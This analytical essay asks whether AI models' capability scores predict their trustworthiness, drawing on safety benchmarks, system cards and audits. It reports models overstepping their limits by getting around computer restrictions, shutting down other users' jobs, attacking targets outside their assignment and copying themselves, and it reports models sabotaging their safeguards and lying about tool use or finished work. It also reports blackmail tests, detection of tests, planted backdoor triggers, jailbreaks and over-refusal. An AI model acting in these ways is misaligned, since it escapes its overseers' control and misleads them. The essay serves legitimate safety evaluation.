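Some failures are missing from the tests because no earlier model could have committed them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models met a restriction on their computer, they would stop and return to the user. This one often kept looking for a way around it and sometimes found one. OpenAI's existing tests, designed for models that worked for shorter periods, did not capture this behaviour. The company discovered it during limited internal use and paused access.

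The relationship between M and G seems to change once models pass some level of skill and persistence. Two models may be equally inclined to finish a task whatever the consequences, but the weaker one gives up because it can't find a way around the obstacle. Its inclination therefore does little harm, and tests detect few problems. In a more capable model, the same inclination leads to unauthorised actions, so G falls even as capability scores, which are part of M, rise.

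Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. It struggled to reproduce in automated audits the long sessions on networked computers where the most serious misbehaviour occurred, so the audits gave it no clear sense of how severe that misbehaviour could be. It saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. Yet on every assessment that isolated the model's own tendencies, all the versions Anthropic used appeared to pose a lower risk than Opus 4.6, the previous leading model.

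The tests may have missed a stronger tendency to get around restrictions than Opus 4.6 had, in which case scores rose while trustworthiness fell. Or the tendency may have been weaker, as Anthropic believes, but more damaging because the model was more capable. Giving Opus 4.6 the same long tasks and access would help to distinguish these explanations, provided that researchers counted its failed attempts to get around restrictions as well as the successful ones.

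Tests of Astra show how much a result can depend on the situation tested. After a security incident in the summer, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a very hard or impossible hacking exercise and could cheat by attacking systems outside its assignment. OpenAI reported on its launch page that Sol had done so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The UK AI Security Institute then built its own test of a related boundary, using a simulated exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

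OpenAI's card says its result of zero is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test used only two planted services. The institute's 12% also calls for caution, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that influenced its actions. Still, for a buyer who wants to know whether Astra will stay within its assignment, one test suggests it always will, while the other suggests it depends on how clearly the assignment is written.

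### Rarer failures with higher stakes

A model can cause more harm than earlier ones without being less trustworthy, which is why Anthropic could call Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest. Alignment tests mostly measure p, the chance that a model fails on a given task, but its expected harm is roughly N × p × L, where N is the number of tasks people give it and L is the average damage from a failure.

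*Overview*, a wiki that condenses the Mythos Preview card, says that the rate of destructive actions (p) fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations, a 31-fold improvement. If the same ratio held in ordinary use, total harm would fall unless the number of tasks times the damage per failure (N × L) rose more than 31-fold. Harm would rise, for example, with ten times as many tasks and four times the damage per failure.

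The card gives reasons to expect both to grow. Anthropic came to use the model widely, often with more access and less human interaction than earlier models had. It also found that reckless actions were unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences. In one case, a researcher asked an earlier version to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

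Some of the alignment results were also worse. When testers began a session with a record of the model already sabotaging its safeguards, the model was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Earlier versions also acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 in a competitive business simulation. "Best-aligned" is a fair summary of the averages, but p had risen in at least one situation.

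For a buyer, the difference between p and L matters most when failures are rare and expensive. Suppose an older model fails once in 100 tasks, at an average cost of $100 per failure, and a newer one fails once in 1,000 tasks, at an average of $5,000. The newer model fails a tenth as often, but its expected damage is $5 per task, compared with $1 for the older one. The newer model would still look much better in a short trial, because most such trials would include none of its failures.

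The firm could still have good reason to buy the newer model. The firm controls N and much of L, because it decides what the model may access and who checks the work. If it restricted the newer model's permissions so that an average failure cost less than $1,000, the newer model would also have the lower expected damage. Anthropic similarly urged its outside users not to deploy Mythos Preview where reckless actions could lead to harm that is hard to reverse.

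Later releases do not show a simple relationship between capability and alignment. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had a similar profile to Mythos Preview on most alignment measures, with some "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". It later rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. A newer model can evidently be a little worse than an older one, but small differences between three models from one company are not evidence of a reversal.

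### Whether new tests keep up

Developers would reply that they update their tests. OpenAI built the test with warnings, and another in which a second AI model blocks a risky command, after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have practised on them. It took half of its fixed set of attack prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. It also wrote new tests based on the failures of its long-running model, and found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If each generation of models gets tests that suit it, the validated range keeps up with the most capable models.

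This reply is probably right about ceilings, which developers can see coming. It is weaker for new abilities, because a test based on an incident can exist only after the incident. The range where tests have been checked therefore lags behind the models, and the first customers are the most exposed. Anthropic recognised a version of this problem in its risk assessment of Mythos Preview. Part of its case for earlier models was that their predecessors had shown no dangerous hidden goals after release. Anthropic gave that argument less weight this time because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. OpenAI also accepts that what justified trust in one generation may not be enough for a more capable one, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*.

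Rebuilding tests also introduces a bias. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of situations, independently of each other. If a developer builds a new test entirely from the old model's failures, the old model will fail all of it and the new one only 10%. This looks like a tenfold improvement, although neither model is more trustworthy. The bias is smaller in practice, because real tests aren't built so selectively and successive models share many weaknesses. But OpenAI says that it built several of its safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models still handled poorly, and that its fixed attack prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. Almost any new model would therefore have shown some of Astra's lead over Sol on those tests.

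A fairer comparison would use situations collected without looking at which model failed in them. Developers would also need to run the old and new models on the same version of the test, as OpenAI does for many of its comparisons. Otherwise, a buyer cannot tell whether a change in the score came from the model or from the test.

A more demanding check is whether the tests predict failures in real work. Before each release, a developer could publish the failure rates it expects in specified kinds of work, then compare them with the rates its monitoring finds after release. If the tests remain valid for newer models, the forecasts should not become less accurate from one generation to the next or consistently underestimate failure rates. The developer could also report what share of the serious incidents after release were of a type it had already tested for. A falling share would mean that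 the models were moving out of the validated range faster than the developer was extending its tests.

Serious incidents are rare, so such a record would take several releases to become informative. Researchers could get evidence sooner by training a model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether the standard tests detect it. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's favourable conclusion about Mythos Preview depends on the assessment being likely to detect a coherently misaligned model, which this kind of experiment can check. But the model trained to misbehave has to be about as capable as the one on sale. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 models in one such study, and it says that Mythos Preview's much greater capability significantly limits its confidence that the findings carry over.

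## What comparisons across many models show

Studies of that kind examine one model closely. Another way to look for a weakening link between measured quality and alignment is to test many models for both capability and safety and see how strongly the results correlate. Capability scores make up most of the measured quality that buyers see. Safety-test results are only a rough proxy for trustworthiness, because models can recognise the tests and the tests can become outdated as models improve.

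### Safety tests that measure capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety and capability scores across dozens of chat models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. When the correlation is high, the safety score gives a buyer little information beyond the capability scores. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

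Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a much broader comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After dropping eight that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings, they checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in the same order.

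Capability tests mostly agreed with one another, and a knowledge test usually matched a reasoning test about as closely as two reasoning tests matched each other. Safety tests often disagreed, even with others of the same kind. The correlation between two tests of refusal, or two tests of bias, was frequently near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked separately at models from before and after October 2024.

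It makes some sense, then, to call one model more capable than another in general, but much less sense to call it safer in general. Some of the disagreement between safety tests is expected, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they did well on refusal tests and badly on tests of over-refusal. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement as proof that the tests are poor, because "safety" may cover several different things.

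Some individual tests seem to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a test of social bias, describes ambiguous situations and asks questions that can't be answered from the description. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. This score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so when it improves, buyers may be seeing better reasoning rather than less bias.

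Results from tests with the same format (such as multiple choice, or free answers graded by an AI model) tended to agree, and sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. This makes it harder to follow the advice to break ties with evidence whose errors are unrelated, because two safety tests on different subjects may still share errors if an AI judge grades both.

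### An audit of agent-safety tests

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone choosing a model to run an agent can rely on a single safety score. The researchers ran four agent-safety benchmarks, with the official code and scoring, on up to 22 models that nine developers had released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. To measure capability, the researchers combined two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into one score.

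The benchmarks ranked the models very differently. Of the 18 models with results on the three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm (0.89 out of 1) but the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge (0.04). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks. Chance in the selection of questions probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because each benchmark's ranking barely changed when the researchers resampled its questions.

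R-Judge's headline score is also flawed because it can reward a model for calling every record unsafe. This F1 score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so that program would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results.

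Wang and colleagues then compared capability with three kinds of behaviour outside the four benchmarks. They measured success at multi-step retail tasks, resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. In those scenarios, Mistral Large misbehaved 85% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini 1%. The researchers later repeated the two safety comparisons with 19 or 20 more models.

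| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, original models | Correlation with capability, enlarged group |
|---|---|---|
| Success at retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaking | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The correlation of −0.44 is not enough to establish the reversal that would justify buying a model below the top, because its 95% interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09. Among the newly added models, the correlation was +0.07, and the interval for the enlarged group was −0.54 to +0.22. These data don't show whether newer models behave differently or the original figure was partly due to chance, because the interval for the change, −0.25 to +0.78, included zero.

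The jailbreak association of +0.34 is probably real, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60. But the interval for the change from +0.08 also included zero, so the association may not have grown.

The audit better supports a contrast between task success and conduct. Across the 20 models with both results, capability's correlation with task success exceeded its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaking by 1.00 (interval 0.49 to 1.48). For those models, the capability score was a decent guide to whether they would complete the task, but not to whether they would behave well. Wang and colleagues couldn't check whether the contrast held in the larger group because they did not repeat the retail tasks.

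If these figures are roughly right, the earlier worked examples, which assumed a correlation of 0.7, overstated how well capability scores predict trustworthiness. With a correlation of 0.34, a model that scores 0.2 standard deviations higher than another on capability would be the more trustworthy of the two 52% of the time, compared with 55% at a correlation of 0.7.

### A trade-off that disappeared

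Across 18 models with results on both R-Judge and AgentHarm, the audit found almost no correlation (+0.02) between recognising harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks. At an early stage, when the audit had only seven such models, the correlation was −0.64, and the models that were better at recognising harmless records seemed to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks. One could easily have built a theory on those seven models, perhaps that a model which stops seeing danger everywhere also becomes too willing to help.

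To see how easily this happens, Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with all 18 models, leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation to −0.22 or +0.39. Another early correlation, between MMLU scores and the ability to recognise harmless records, also weakened as models were added, from 0.85 across the first nine to 0.16 across 20.

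A firm comparing its finalists has fewer than seven models. If the most capable one has the worst safety results, like the top scorers in the constructed reversal, that model deserves a closer look, but the pattern is almost no evidence about capable models in general.

### Lower safety scores among stronger models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models and reported that safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newly released models.

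The lab's definition of a safety score explains much of this. For collusion, it told ten AI agents to defraud 100 simulated users on a social platform, and the safety score was one minus the share of users who lost money. Agents running on Llama and Qwen-2.5 models defrauded between 1% and 4% of the users, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agents defrauded up to 17% and DeepSeek-R1's 41%. The weaker models started conversations with potential victims but rarely got money from them, so their high safety scores came largely from being bad at fraud. The persuasion score is likewise one minus the share of successful attempts.

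These results show that stronger models can do more damage when misused. That matters to society and perhaps to the buyer's security team, but it is different from a model being less faithful to its own user. The models' willingness to comply also had some effect on the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused an obviously fraudulent task, while DeepSeek-R1, which had comparable scores on standard benchmarks, was much more likely to comply.

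The lab's honesty test separates conduct from ability more cleanly. The lab first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, and checks whether the two answers match, so a model that is wrong about the facts can still pass. Across the 21 versions tested (the lab ran some models both with and without extended reasoning), the rank correlation between honesty and the GPQA knowledge score is about +0.14.

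The strongest models differed widely in honesty, which the average obscures. The six versions with the highest GPQA scores included both the least honest version overall, DeepSeek-V3 at 45%, and the most honest, Claude Sonnet 4 at 94%. A buyer who shortlisted these six by GPQA score would have raised average honesty only from about 58% to 64%.

Newer models show a similarly flat pattern on *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Greater capability came with little improvement in safety, though no clear decline. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.61 on capability but only 0.11 on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models but was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points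 lower on capability.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove ability from the comparison. They gave each model two tools that could each complete its task, warned it not to use the harmful one, and made the safe one keep returning errors. They then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for choosing the harmful tool reached 79.0%, while OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score of the leading models. Overall, a model's general capability was only weakly related to its choice of tool.

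The choice did depend on how the tools were labelled. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, though the tools' functions and the warnings stayed the same. A safety ranking can therefore depend on how plainly the test marks the danger, and commands in a firm's own systems are not named after the harm they could do.

### The case that alignment improves with capability

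Some people reasonably expect more capable models to be better aligned. A model has to understand an instruction to follow it, and a model that can predict the consequences of an action is more likely to avoid a harmful one. Safety training may also work better on a model that can understand the purpose of a rule.

Wang and colleagues got their best numbers by comparing each developer's models only with one another. They did this for the six developers with at least four models in the enlarged group.

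| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, which make many of the models on a frontier shortlist, the more capable models tended to be safer on both measures. An optimist could attribute the difference between these results and the negative figures elsewhere to how hard each developer works at alignment.

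These samples are too small to support such a strong conclusion. With five models, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.46 to +0.98, and four models with unrelated scores would produce Mistral's perfect −1.00 by chance one time in 24. The average correlation across the six developers, giving more weight to those with more models, was −0.14 for blackmail and leaking and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Qwen's correlations on the two measures were strong but had opposite signs, which is hard to reconcile with any simple relationship between capability and alignment.

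A developer's more capable models are usually its newer ones, and have had newer safety training. Whether capability or training made a model safer hardly matters to a customer deciding whether to accept an upgrade from the same provider. It matters a great deal to someone comparing providers, because another company's capable model may not have had the same training.

The optimists' other main evidence concerns reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models with 56 jailbreak techniques and attributed the safety of the top three to how they reason and check themselves before answering. But two of those three are OpenAI's open models, so OpenAI's training may partly explain their safety. The study also found that later rounds of training, and training one model on another's outputs, can weaken safety.

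Shanghai AI Lab found that one model behaved better when it reasoned first and another behaved worse. It asked models to keep an overloaded computer service running and counted how often they made far more copies of themselves than the job required. Qwen3-32B did so 80% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it did not. On the honesty test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with extended reasoning (69%) than without it (74%).

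### Different flaws, different trends

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, argues that people reach opposite conclusions because they treat alignment as one property. He reviewed earlier studies, most of which compare a few sizes of the same model, and found that some aspects of alignment improved with size, some worsened and some showed no trend. Larger models were more likely to agree with the user's stated opinion (*sycophancy*) and more susceptible to poisoned training data. They were also better at judging how confident to be, and larger models trained on human feedback were harder for testers to provoke into bad behaviour. In one comparison of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), resistance to jailbreaks had no relation to size within a family.

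Canale then measured how much training it takes to correct a flaw as models grow. He writes the effort as

B = aN^α

where N is the model's size, a is a constant, and the exponent α shows how fast the effort grows. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model, so a developer can correct the flaw with a shrinking share of its budget. If α is above 1, the correction takes a growing share.

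He trained small corrections into Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed standard. The exponent relating compute to model size was −0.05 for false answers, so the compute needed was about the same at every size. For risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power, it was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needs about three times the compute. For sycophancy it was 0.89, or 0.83 with two extra training runs, and the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the true value is below 1.

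This is mildly good news, but larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, which accounts for much of their apparent advantage on that flaw. The effort for false answers and risky dispositions also rose faster among the larger models, and at 72 billion parameters it may have been growing about as fast as model size. Canale makes no claim about which pattern holds for current frontier models.

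Before corrective training, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose with model size, from 61% to 96%. A modest amount of this training lowered the share even in large models. The sycophancy of a model on sale may therefore depend more on whether its developer trained against it than on how capable the model is.

Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger set off. Safety training that included the trigger quickly removed the behaviour at all five model sizes tested, but the behaviour survived at four of them when the training left the trigger out. A developer can therefore fix the flaws its tests reveal and leave a hidden one in place, which improves measured quality more than trustworthiness. The experiment provides little evidence about whether hidden flaws grow with capability, because the planted behaviour was in a separate component that the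 safety training could not change.

### How many models it would take

If capability and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.7 across all models on the market, the correlation among the most capable tenth would fall to 0.37 simply because their capability scores span a narrower range. A direct study of frontier models would therefore have to distinguish 0.37, which would mean that the underlying relationship still holds, from zero, which would mean that capability scores no longer help to rank the top models by trustworthiness.

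A standard approximation gives the number of models needed to detect a correlation ρ:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh ρ)² + 3

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it is real. Applying artanh to a correlation makes its errors roughly normal. For ρ = 0.37, artanh ρ is 0.388 and n is about 55.

There are perhaps five frontier models at a time. If a researcher measured a correlation of 0.37 among five models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.76 to +0.94, which is consistent with nearly every position in the debate. A strong reversal would be easier to detect, but telling −0.37 from +0.37 would still take about 16 models, roughly three times as many as there are.

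Fifty-five models is also an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that the researcher can measure trustworthiness without error. The two halves of the blackmail-and-leaking test agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.70. That much noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.37 to about 0.31, and detecting it would take about 80 models. If the market-wide correlation is 0.34 instead of 0.7, restricted range would reduce it to about 0.15 in the top tenth, and detecting that would take roughly 350 models.

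The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but models from one developer share data and methods and are often built from the same earlier model. Five models from one company therefore contain less information than five from different companies. If each developer supplies five models, and differences between developers account for half the variation in both capability and trustworthiness, the number of models needed roughly doubles, to about 110. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole model families when they calculate their intervals, and Wang and colleagues check many of their results by resampling or leaving out whole developers.

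Waiting for more models to come out has limited value. Frontier models from different years differ in both capability and safety training, so pooling them would mostly measure how the field has changed over time, while a buyer needs to know how models on sale at the same time compare. A researcher could calculate the correlation separately within each shortlist of five and then combine the results, but by the same approximation this would take about 26 shortlists, or 13 years of releases if all the frontier models were replaced twice a year.

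So the lack of a proven reversal among the most capable models is weak evidence that none exists, and a chart of this year's leading models is also weak evidence for a reversal.

### What the developer's name adds

The most useful finding for a buyer may be that models from different companies can behave very differently even when their capability scores are similar. Wang and colleagues picked out three such models. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

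For the seven developers with at least three models, Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety rankings for capability and measured how much of the remaining variation was between developers. It was 51% for blackmail and leaking, and 67% for jailbreaks. Sorting the same 33 models into seven groups at random would give about 19% on average. The groups are small and the capability score leaves out planning and tool use, so these results do not prove that the developers' methods caused the differences.

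Shanghai AI Lab saw a similar contrast in its test with the overloaded service. Qwen-2.5-72B made far too many copies of itself every time, while Claude Sonnet 4, which was at least as capable, finished the task without ever doing so. The lab thinks safety training probably explains the difference.

A firm could reasonably give a developer's record more weight than a small lead in capability. This would help most when the shortlist includes companies with very different records, such as one offering a cheap open model and one that invests heavily in safety. It helps much less in choosing between Claude and GPT. In the audit's jailbreak test, models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 0.98 to 0.99, while Mistral Large scored 0.09. Once a buyer has limited the shortlist to developers with good records, the range of records is narrow too, so knowing the developer no longer helps the buyer choose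 among the remaining models.

A good record on one kind of conduct may not extend to another. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most honest model in Shanghai AI Lab's comparison, but it changed people's opinions often enough to cross the lab's warning line for persuasion. The firm therefore needs the developer's record on the behaviour that matters for its own job. Even so, much of the variation is between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 was the most resistant to pressure in *PropensityBench*, while the restraint of OpenAI's o4-mini depended heavily on what the tools were called.

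A customer's months of experience with an older model from the same developer are therefore somewhat useful. This is a reason to keep the logs and incident reports when the old model is retired, and to check first whether its successor repeats the same failures.

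## Whether test results still predict behaviour in use

Comparisons across many models mostly check one test against another. Checking whether a test result predicts behaviour in use requires records of how the same model behaved in real work, which usually only the developer has. OpenAI published two such comparisons in 2026. In one, a test was too harsh on every model but still useful for comparing them. In the other, a standard kind of safety test did little better than chance at predicting whether a new version would misbehave more or less than the old one.

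### A test that was harsher than real work

In a study published on 3 November, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models often recognised the test, mentioning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. They succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, but this depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. Their success rate was 61.3% when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

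A likely explanation is that a mid-task warning can look like a planted instruction, and a model that thinks it should ignore planted instructions will ignore the warning too. The percentages alone don't prove this, because the warnings that looked most like an attack may also have been the easiest to dismiss. OpenAI says its experiments suggest that models' beliefs about a test's purpose help explain the gap.

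A test can be badly biased and still rank models correctly if it lowers every model's score by the same amount. The ranking can change only if the discrepancy ξ differs between models.

The differences were large here. If a model respected warnings 85% of the time in use and lost 37.4 points on the test, it would score 47.6. A model that respected them only 60% of the time but lost 10.2 points would score higher, at 49.8. Even so, OpenAI reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in use. The test therefore seems to help in choosing between these models, but it would badly mislead a firm that used the score to estimate how often a model will ignore a warning in use.

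With only six models, a correlation of 0.8 between test and use would have a 95% interval from about −0.03 to +0.98. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately. Because all six models came from one developer, the agreement may partly reflect general progress. If newer models do better at most things, a test can rank them correctly without measuring respect for warnings very well.

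The study can't show whether the test would rank Claude against GPT correctly. If one company's models were better at detecting the test's purpose, they would score higher without being any more careful in use. Checking this would require the same test and similar usage records from both companies. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models (OpenAI, 2025), but sharing customers' private conversations would be much harder.

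### Replaying real conversations before release

The other comparison, which OpenAI released in June 2026, covers many more kinds of behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims of having finished work. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they ran the same grader on its real conversations to check the forecast.

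The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Their forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For the last one, GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts after release but before looking at the results.

The study compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test from OpenAI's system cards that consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the rate of such content in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one version to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

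The 54% is weaker evidence against the test than it seems. Three of the six misses concerned extremist content, where every version had a perfect test score, so the test predicted no change, but the rate in use rose, fell and rose again. Without those three ties, the test was right in 7 of 10 cases. With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for its accuracy is also wide, from 25% to 81%. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where little changed, the simulation was right 20 times and the test 16 times.

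The simulation still looks like the better predictor of behaviour in use. In five of the 13 cases it was right and the test was wrong, and the reverse never happened.

On test prompts about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers 4.1% of the time, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but in real conversations the rate of unsafe replies fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because earlier models failed on them, so they are a poor sample of what people normally ask. A new version can do worse on them while doing better on the ordinary requests that make up nearly all its use.

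This helps to reconcile the 54% with Hsu and Arnesen's more encouraging result. They compared a test with similar situations from real work, whereas Challenging Prompts is unrepresentative by design. They also looked at the overall pattern across six models, while Williams and colleagues asked whether a rate would rise or fall from one version to the next. A test that correlates at 0.7 with behaviour in use will put about three-quarters of randomly chosen pairs of models in the right order, but it will do worse on pairs that are close together, as successive versions often are. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 13 cases were the ones with large changes in use, so the choice of prompts probably matters more.

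Someone deciding whether to accept a provider's upgrade needs to know the direction of change, so the weaker result is more relevant to them.

### How far to trust the simulation

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score was no better than that of the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its advantage appeared among the kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer on 8 of 11.

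The simulation's best forecast was for a category called "lying about tools". The rate rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation had forecast 198. A customer who assumed the rate would stay the same would have underestimated it by a factor of about three. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real set-ups, which better engineering could reduce.

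The measured rate was higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2 in 13 of the 20 categories, although some of the increases were tiny. One pair of versions isn't enough to show a general reversal, and the rates often varied more during one model's time in service than they did between models, perhaps because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the model. But an upgrade may not be safer in every respect, and a model's behaviour may change after release.

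Replaying real conversations also largely prevents models from recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out evaluations, it flagged 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones, compared with at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

For a company, the main limitation of these forecasts is that they exclude conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, the service through which firms connect models to their own software. Nobody has therefore validated the forecasts for agents that a firm runs through the API.

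Agents are also harder to simulate, because a single job can involve hundreds of actions that depend on files and outside services. The researchers tried to simulate them using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with another AI model imitating the tools' responses. At first, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the judge made that mistake 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

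Simulations are still unlikely to catch very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

### What outsiders can check with public data

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether people without OpenAI's records could use the same method. They replayed roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by their rates on WildChat and in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, which is a useful signal from conversations two or three years old. However, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour that a firm buying an agent would most want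 to predict, because they are the most closely connected to agents' work. One example is misrepresenting whether a job was finished.

They also had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. Eleven of those models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (0.97). This is surprising, since Desai and colleagues found that safety tests often disagree. Sheahan and Carroll think both methods may detect a broad quality of safety that extends to serious cases, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures such as invented facts, but they don't know which. The rankings may also agree because newer models have improved on both measures.

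The agreement is also between two tests. Sheahan and Carroll had no usage records for the other companies' models, so their work can't show whether the ranking across companies holds in use. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A different judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Evidence from measures of performance

Researchers have checked performance rankings more directly and found that a ranking from tests can easily fail to hold in use. These results concern how well systems do a job, not whether they follow their instructions.

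Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that people should judge a benchmark by its *predictive validity*, meaning how well its ranking matches the ranking on new cases. They draw on a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. Among 20 teams in the planning part, the rank correlation between the public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation was 0.69. Scores were 11.3 points lower on average in the hidden evaluation. As with the test of warnings, the scores were inaccurate but much of the ranking stayed the same, although here the public scores were too high.

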